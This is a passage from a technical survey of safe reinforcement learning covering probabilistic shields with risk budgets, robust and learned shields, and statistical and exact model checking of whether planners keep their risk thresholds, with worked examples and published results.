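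In a second test, a forklift had to avoid other forklifts in a warehouse. Shielding its decisions at only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%, and shielding more crossings had very little effect. A designer can therefore save computation by shielding only the most dangerous places.

### How small risks add up

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to failure with high probability. They calculate the risk of each action assuming that the agent acts safely afterwards, but the shield lets the agent take another risk at the next step.

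Suppose a shield allows an added risk of 0.001 at each step, and the agent uses all of it for 100 steps. It survives with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905, so its total risk is about 9.5%. After 1,000 steps, the total is about 63%.

A designer who knows how long the mission will last can choose a lower limit for each step. For example, limiting each step's risk to about 0.0001 would keep the total risk of a 1,000-step mission to about 0.1. But that limit would also forbid a single step with a risk of 0.01, even if the agent took no other risks and the reward was large.

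### A shield with a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total risk by adding a risk budget to the state. Their "safety level" q is the highest probability of failure still permitted from the current state onwards. It starts at the designer's limit Δ. At each step, the learner chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and also proposes a new level for every state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

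- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
- The new level for each state is at least β, an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of failure from that state.

Kurečka and colleagues set essentially the same conditions for sound budget updates in tree search. The shield checks them against a known model, whereas Threshold UCT relies on estimates from simulations.

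Suppose again that the robot's road is equally likely to lead to the junction or to the gully, where a risk of 0.18 is unavoidable, and that the limit is 0.15. The gully needs a level of at least 0.18, which leaves at most 0.12 for the junction. With that level, the robot can take the ledge with probability 0.6. The shield also permits the learner to assign 0.3 to the gully and 0 to the junction, which wastes the budget. The shield only excludes unsafe divisions of the budget, so the learner has to find a good one by trial and error.

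By the safety theorem, every policy that depends only on the current state and level has a total risk of at most Δ. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If, from every state, the probability of failing within n steps is at most the level there, then the probability of failing within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the next levels, which is at most the current level. The bound holds for every n, so it also holds for missions of unlimited length.

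Another theorem shows that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. If β is too high, the best shielded policy may earn less reward, but this loss disappears as β approaches the true value, provided at least one policy has risk strictly below Δ.

The theorems assume that the model is finite, that the probabilities of everything affecting safety are known, and that β is a true upper bound on the lowest achievable risk. Ordinary dynamic programming approaches the lowest risk from below, so if it stops early, the shield could accept a risk level too low for any policy to achieve. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which computes a lower and an upper bound and narrows the gap between them.

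The shield's guarantee holds from the first training episode, which CPO and Lagrangian methods cannot offer. But it only limits the probability of failure in each episode, so failures can still add up over training. With a limit of 0.01, a learner whose failure probability was always at that limit would fail about ten times in 1,000 episodes. If each failure destroys a robot, the designer may want a much lower limit during training than afterwards.

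### What the budget cost in the tests

The tests used PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, with and without the shield. The tasks were a media streaming buffer, four grid worlds and a version of PAC-MAN with one ghost. Their safety models had between 81 and just over 100,000 states, and the limits on total risk ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The paper does not report how long it took to compute β.

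The shielded learner stayed within its limit throughout training and earned a reward at or near the maximum of 1 in all four grid worlds. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, but much more slowly in the two bridge tasks, where PPO immediately found the direct path past the lava and the shielded learner had to find a longer, safer one.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint, but they did clearly worse than the shielded learner overall. With a much looser limit of 0.5, CPO found the optimal policy in two of the tasks, though far more slowly than the shielded learner.

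This comparison favours the shield, which starts with an exact safety model, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have to learn which situations are dangerous by encountering them. The grid worlds are also a weak test of how much safety reduces reward, because the safe route leads to the same reward as the dangerous one.

### Why a shield must block some safe policies

The learner in this method must propose safety levels as well as actions. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study shields for agents that choose only actions, and prove that such shields involve an unavoidable conflict.

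In the RAlph example, the road leads at random to one of two identical junctions, and the risk limit allows a policy that takes the ledge at either junction but not at both. When the robot reaches one junction and heads for the ledge, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done at the other. Allowing the ledge at both junctions would therefore permit an unsafe policy, but blocking it at either one would interfere with a safe policy.

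Heck and colleagues show that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state problem in which no shield can both be safe and allow every safe policy. The safety levels avoid this conflict because the learner has to commit to a level for both junctions before it knows where the road leads. But a finished policy that outputs only actions can't use the safety levels.

For such policies, Heck and colleagues propose a shield that becomes more permissive with experience. At first it allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks each choice it blocked and allows that choice in future if even the riskiest policy it would then permit meets the limit. In the example, the shield comes to allow the ledge only at the junction where the robot first tries to use it.

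The shield must not update during an episode. If it did, it would permit the ledge at whichever junction the robot had just reached, as RAlph's budget update does.

The table shows the results for agents that ignored safety, with a limit of 0.2 on total risk. It compares this online shield with one that limits the added risk of each step and one that allows only the safest actions. The percentages are the shares of the agents' choices that each shield allowed.

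| Task (states) | Risk without shield | Safest actions only: allowed | Per-step limit: risk | Allowed | Online shield: risk | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (15) | 0.125 | 2% | 0.125 | 74% | 0.125 | 94% |
| Power management (797) | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479 | about 100% | 0.062 | 87% |
| Drone delivery (1,859) | 0.240 | 21% | 0.240 | about 100% | 0.160 | 54% |
| Drone delivery, second version (87,000) | 0.912 | 16% | 0.139 | 92% | 0.197 | 73% |

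The per-step limit had almost no effect in two of the tasks, and the agent exceeded the total limit in both. In the last task, the per-step limit led to lower risk and fewer blocked choices than the online shield, but a designer could not have known this without calculating the total risk.

Computing the lowest risks took under a second for each model. The online shield then checked between 700 and 1,800 choices per second and used less than 500 MB of extra memory. The comparison does not include reward, and a shield that blocks few choices could still block the most valuable ones.

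### When the safety model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the safety model. Alshiekh and colleagues call needing this model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because nobody can say which actions are safe without knowing something about their effects.

The shield construction also stops restricting actions once the environment violates the model. If the water tank filled at 3 litres per second, which the model rules out, the game would count as won and the shield would allow every action from then on. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only environments that match the model. A designer should replace this rule with a safe fallback, such as shutting off the water.

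*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically generates the model for a family of simulated grid worlds and computes the shield once before training. The tool can also treat another agent as an opponent that always makes the most dangerous move. A physical robot's environment has no source code from which to generate a model, so the designer has to estimate the probabilities from data.

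*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) accounts for errors in these estimates. The method uses recorded transitions to calculate a range for each unknown probability, so that with high confidence all the ranges contain the true values. The shield then applies a risk budget as before, but assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges.

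Suppose the robot has slipped 40 times in 200 crossings of the ledge. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 95% confidence that the probability of a slip is at most 0.287. With a risk limit of 0.1, the shield would let the robot take the ledge with probability 0.35 instead of 0.5. If the true probability of a slip is 0.2, the expected reward is 6.1 instead of 7. After 20,000 crossings with the same proportion of slips, the bound would be 0.209 and the expected reward 6.9. A lack of data therefore lowers the expected reward without making the robot less safe.

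Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for every model within the ranges. In their experiments, these shields kept the agent safe, and its reward recovered as the number of samples grew. With shields built from single estimates, the agent could violate the limit.

Running those 200 crossings with real robots would destroy about 40 robots. The paper assumes that the designer has records of earlier runs or a simulator. But if the simulator's ice is less slippery than the real ice, more samples only narrow the range around the wrong value.

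Other methods learn the model while the agent is acting. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the transition probabilities as the agent explores and recompute the shield from them. They must decide when to recompute it and how much safety to give up for exploration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. When necessary, it hands control to a safe backup policy, which the designer must have working in advance. The method is proven safe with high probability once the model is properly calibrated, so the designer needs some other protection until then.

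A learned critic can also replace the safety model. *ProSh* (2025) keeps a risk budget in the state but relies on a critic to estimate the risk of a backup policy. Its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and the theory focuses on deterministic environments. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to predict whether an option, a sequence of actions that the agent selects as a unit, will finish safely. They report that training in a simulated city was considerably safer than with shields that look only one step ahead, with the same task performance.

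These critics make shields usable where nobody can write down a model, but a shield that relies on a critic will allow any dangerous action whose risk the critic underestimates. ConstrainedZero and C-MCTS have the same weakness.

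## Measuring whether a planner keeps its threshold

Planners that learn, or that search under a time limit, rarely come with a useful proof about the policy they follow, so the designer has to measure its risk. The simplest way is to run test missions and report the fraction that fail. Statistical model checking also runs missions, but the designer first chooses an error margin and a confidence level, which determine how many missions to run. Exact checking calculates the failure probability from the model, without running missions. This is possible because once the policy fixes every action, only the outcomes are random, and the model becomes a Markov chain.

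| Method | What it needs | State space | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over test missions | A simulator or the real system | Any size | An estimate |
| Statistical model checking | An executable model and a precise definition of failure | Any size | An estimate with a stated error and confidence |
| Exact checking | All transition probabilities, and the policy's action in every state it reaches | Small enough to fit in memory | The risk in the model |

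### How many missions a test needs

A planner whose true risk of failure is p per mission completes n independent missions without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this probability first drops below 0.05 at n = 299, so 299 missions without a failure show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% takes 2,995 such missions. The required number is roughly 3 divided by the risk limit.

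The confidence level describes the test. A planner whose risk is at or above the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. The designer can also allow a few failures, provided they choose the number of missions beforehand:

| Limit on risk | Missions with no failures | With at most 1 failure | With at most 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

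The shortest test, 299 missions with no failures allowed, rejects many good planners. A planner with a true risk of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of at least one failure in those missions. Longer tests that allow some failures reject fewer such planners.

Repeated testing can allow a bad planner to pass. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a planner, each with a risk of exactly 1%, and deploys one that completes 299 missions without a failure. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing them all, but the chance that at least one does is 64%. The team should therefore test the version it picks on new missions.

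No number of missions can confirm a limit of exactly zero. After 1,000 missions without a failure, the true risk could still be 0.3%.

### RAlph's published risks

Brázdil and colleagues ran 1,000 test missions in each setting, which is enough to calculate an upper limit on the true risk. The table gives these upper limits at 95% confidence, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) use the same method in statistical model checking of neural-network controllers.

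| Problem | Threshold | Measured risk | Upper limit | Compliance shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.111 | No |
| Maze 1 | 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.218 | Yes |
| Maze 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Maze 4 | 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.076 | Yes |
| Random walk (50 states) | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.046 | Yes |
| Random walk (200 states) | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.013 | Yes |

For the first row, the usual normal approximation gives a slightly smaller upper limit, 0.109, and leads to the same conclusion. RAlph may well have kept to the threshold in that case, but the test can't confirm it. With a threshold of 0.1 and 1,000 missions, a planner passes only if it has at most 84 failures, and RAlph had 94. If its measured risk stayed at 0.094, it would take about 6,900 missions to bring the upper limit below 0.1.

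This is a problem for planners that work as intended, because the best randomised policy often uses the whole risk budget. Its true risk then equals the threshold, and a test is unlikely to show that it is lower. A designer can allow for this by planning with a stricter threshold than the one they test. A planner with a true risk of 0.08 would pass a test of 1,800 missions against a limit of 0.1 about nine times in ten, but it gives up the reward that the unused 0.02 of risk could have earned.

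These limits also apply only to the trained predictor that Brázdil and colleagues tested. Another training run could produce a better or worse predictor, so a claim about the algorithm in general requires several training runs.

### Threshold UCT's looser test

In Manhattan, Threshold UCT's average cost was within the limit Δ in about 74% of configurations, but the planner passed the statistical test of Kurečka and colleagues in all of them. The second figure is higher because the test allows a margin of 0.05. A planner passes if we can reject, at the 5% significance level, the hypothesis that its expected cost is above Δ + 0.05.

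Suppose the limit Δ is 0.3 and the planner's average cost over 300 missions is 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between missions. The planner passes the test even though its average is above the limit, because the upper 95% confidence bound on its expected cost is about 0.339, which is below 0.35. The 100% result therefore means that any excess was probably below 0.05 in each configuration, but the planner may still have exceeded Δ in some of them.

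Some margin is reasonable, because a planner with an expected cost of exactly Δ would fail a test against Δ about 95% of the time. But a fixed margin of 0.05 loosens small limits proportionally more than large ones. The Manhattan limits range from 0 to 0.6, and the margin is a twelfth of the limit at 0.6 but a third at 0.15. At 0, where the planner is not allowed to deliver any job late, the test passes a planner that delivers almost one job late every two missions.

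In the Avoid mazes, a cost of 1 means the robot is lost. Under a limit of zero, a planner could lose nine robots in 300 missions and still pass. Reporting the upper confidence limit for each configuration would let readers apply their own margin.

### Statistical model checking on Racetrack

A learned policy may copy an expert's actions with nearly perfect accuracy and still fail often. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of a policy for crossing a frozen lake that differs from the expert in only one state, where its action leads into a hole. The paper therefore recommends simulating whole missions with statistical model checking.

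*Deep Statistical Model Checking* describes a way to measure whether a neural network keeps its threshold. The checker simulates a formal model of the task and queries the network for an action at every step, treating the network as a black box. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that the method still needs a formal model that a program can execute.

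The developers tested the method on Racetrack, in which a car must reach a finish line on a grid without hitting a wall. The network chooses one of nine accelerations at each step, and with probability 0.2 the chosen acceleration has no effect. For every cell of the track, the checker estimated the probability that a car starting there at rest would crash. The error had to be at most 0.01 with 95% confidence.

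A standard worst-case formula gives the number of missions for an error ε and a permitted probability κ of exceeding it:

n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, this comes to 18,445 missions per cell. Methods that adapt to the results need fewer when most missions end the same way. For example, about 1,800 would be enough if the true crash probability were 0.05.

The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest of the three tracks but above 0.5 over large areas on the other two, even though the developers had picked the networks with the highest returns in training.

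In another comparison, the network's average return on the largest track rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, but its probability of reaching the finish from one area near the start fell below 0.25. A designer who looked only at the training curve would have missed this drop and deployed the later network.

The developers also divided the largest track into smaller and smaller cells, which increased the model to almost 150 million states. The time to check one starting cell grew roughly in proportion to the size of the map, because missions took more steps, while the number of missions hardly changed. Partly trained networks took the longest to check because their results varied most, while poor networks crashed quickly and good ones usually finished.

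The confidence level applies to each cell separately, so up to one estimate in twenty may be off by more than 0.01. An error of 0.01 would also be far too large for a risk limit of 0.001.

*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) extends statistical model checking to several objectives, so it suits problems with both a reward and a risk.

### Exact checking with COOL-MC

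*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates the risk of a trained network without sampling. The tool builds a Markov chain from the initial state by querying the network for an action and adding every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. The model checker Storm then calculates the risk from the chain.

The risk r(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 in a state from which failure is impossible. In any other state, it is the average risk of the next states, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose each attempt to cross a ledge succeeds with probability 0.7, ends in the pit with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it was with probability 0.2. If the policy keeps trying, r = 0.1 + 0.2r, so the risk is 0.125.

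The chain can be much smaller than the full model because it omits actions the policy never takes. The table shows some of the results obtained on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Task | States in full model | States in chain | Transitions in full model | Transitions in chain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 5 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1.08 million | 1 million | 119 million | 29 million | 56 min |
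| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1.89 million | 1.77 million | 212 million | 52 million | 70 min |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3.15 million | 2.99 million | 360 million | 89 million | Failed |

In the taxi task, the calculated probability of running out of fuel was 0, which no number of test missions could establish. In collision avoidance, the policy still reached almost every state, so the model became smaller mainly by dropping the transitions of unused actions. This reduction made it possible to check the 10 × 10 grid, whose full model exceeded Storm's memory. Building the chain took most of the time because the tool has to query the network in every state.

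COOL-MC can also account for an imprecise sensor. If a fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows any action that the network would choose at one of those levels, then calculates the best and worst possible results.

A check that assumes a randomised policy always takes its most likely action can misstate the risk. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) notes that an earlier tool works this way. If the sample-collecting robot takes the ledge with probability 0.6, such a check would report a risk of 0.2 instead of 0.12. With a probability of 0.4, it would report 0 instead of 0.08. The paper's own method includes every action with a probability above zero.

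*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied COOL-MC to a model of intensive care built from about 17,000 patient records. The model has 717 states and 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses. Checking the full model showed that the highest survival probability under any policy is 0.8751 and the lowest is 0.633. Therefore, no policy in this model can meet a limit of 0.1 on the probability of death. Tests of a single planner could not establish this.

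The trained network also had a survival probability of 0.8751, which confirms that its survival probability in the model was still optimal. This is a modest result, because the network first learned to copy an optimal policy, and a shield then replaced every suboptimal action during further training.

COOL-MC handles only policies that depend solely on the current state. CARL's policies qualify, though the tool would have to handle their randomisation correctly. Threshold UCT and RAlph also depend on the remaining budget and on random simulations. Checking them exactly would require adding the budget to the state and calculating the probability of every possible search result, so sampling is the practical choice. Sampling is also simpler for robots with continuous positions and speeds, which don't have a finite list of states.

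### Comparing planners fairly

Risk alone is a poor measure of a planner, because a robot that never leaves its capsule meets any risk limit. CC-POMCP was nearly as inactive in Manhattan, where it declined almost every job. Reward alone is just as misleading, since a planner can usually earn more by breaking the limit. At the sample-collecting robot's junction, always taking the ledge earns a reward of 10, while the best policy within the limit earns 7.

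Kurečka and colleagues therefore compare rewards only in configurations where both planners passed the looser test. This is the right rule, but it means that a planner's average depends on which planner it is compared with. For example, Threshold UCT's average covers different configurations when it is compared with CC-POMCP than when it is compared with RAMCP. If a planner complies only on easy maps, its rewards are compared only on those maps, so readers also need to know how often each planner complied.

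Averages over successful missions need similar caution. In maze 3 with a limit of 0, RAMCP lost 65% of its robots and RAlph lost none, yet the surviving robots earned nearly the same on average, 279 for RAMCP and 281 for RAlph. Over all missions, RAMCP averaged only 93.

In maze 1 with a risk limit of 0.1, RAMCP does better than RAlph if judged by the safety test alone. It had 82 failures in 1,000 missions, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.098, so it passes and RAlph does not. But it earned only 30.8, against 46.8 for RAlph. With a risk limit of 0, RAlph had no failures and earned 40, so it was safer and earned more than RAMCP did with a limit of 0.1.

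If a designer chose randomly between RAlph's policies for risk limits of 0 and 0.1, weighted to match RAMCP's measured risk of 0.082, the average reward would be about 45.9, or about 50% more than RAMCP earned. The measured risks are uncertain, but the difference in reward is too large for that to change which planner earns more at equal risk.

### Errors that a simulator can't reveal

Testing a planner in the simulator it used for planning can reveal a poor search or a bad predictor, but not an error in the simulator. In the earlier example, suppose the robot slips on the ledge with probability 0.3 instead of the modelled 0.2, so the even mixture has a true risk of 0.15. A million missions in the simulator would still give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0994 to 0.1006, and exact checking of the same model would give 0.1.

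The designer could detect the error from real missions, but would need about 360 of them, and would lose around 54 robots, to have a 90% chance of showing that the risk is above 0.1. The designer could instead measure the slips on a low practice ledge, where a fall does no harm. About 155 crossings would give the same chance of showing that the slip probability is above 0.2.

A designer can also deliberately change the simulator. In one Racetrack test, the chosen acceleration failed half the time instead of a fifth. The network's probability of reaching the finish then matched the best achievable value only near the finish line. Because the developers had calculated the best value for the harder conditions, they could tell that the network's choices, and not just the slippery track, lowered its probability of finishing from farther away.

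The sepsis policy may have a similar weakness. Gross removed the network's inputs one at a time and found that it relied mainly on the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. A second method ranked this input as the most important in 93.4% of states. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That strategy works in the model but might fail with patients whose earlier treatment followed different rules. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and the model's creators say it should not guide medical practice.

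None of the three methods counts a failure that nobody has labelled. The sepsis model records only whether the patient is alive after 90 days, so two treatments with the same survival rate would score the same even if one left survivors with permanent kidney damage. More missions would not reveal such failures, so someone who knows the task has to look through recorded missions, including those labelled successful, for harm that the labels leave out.
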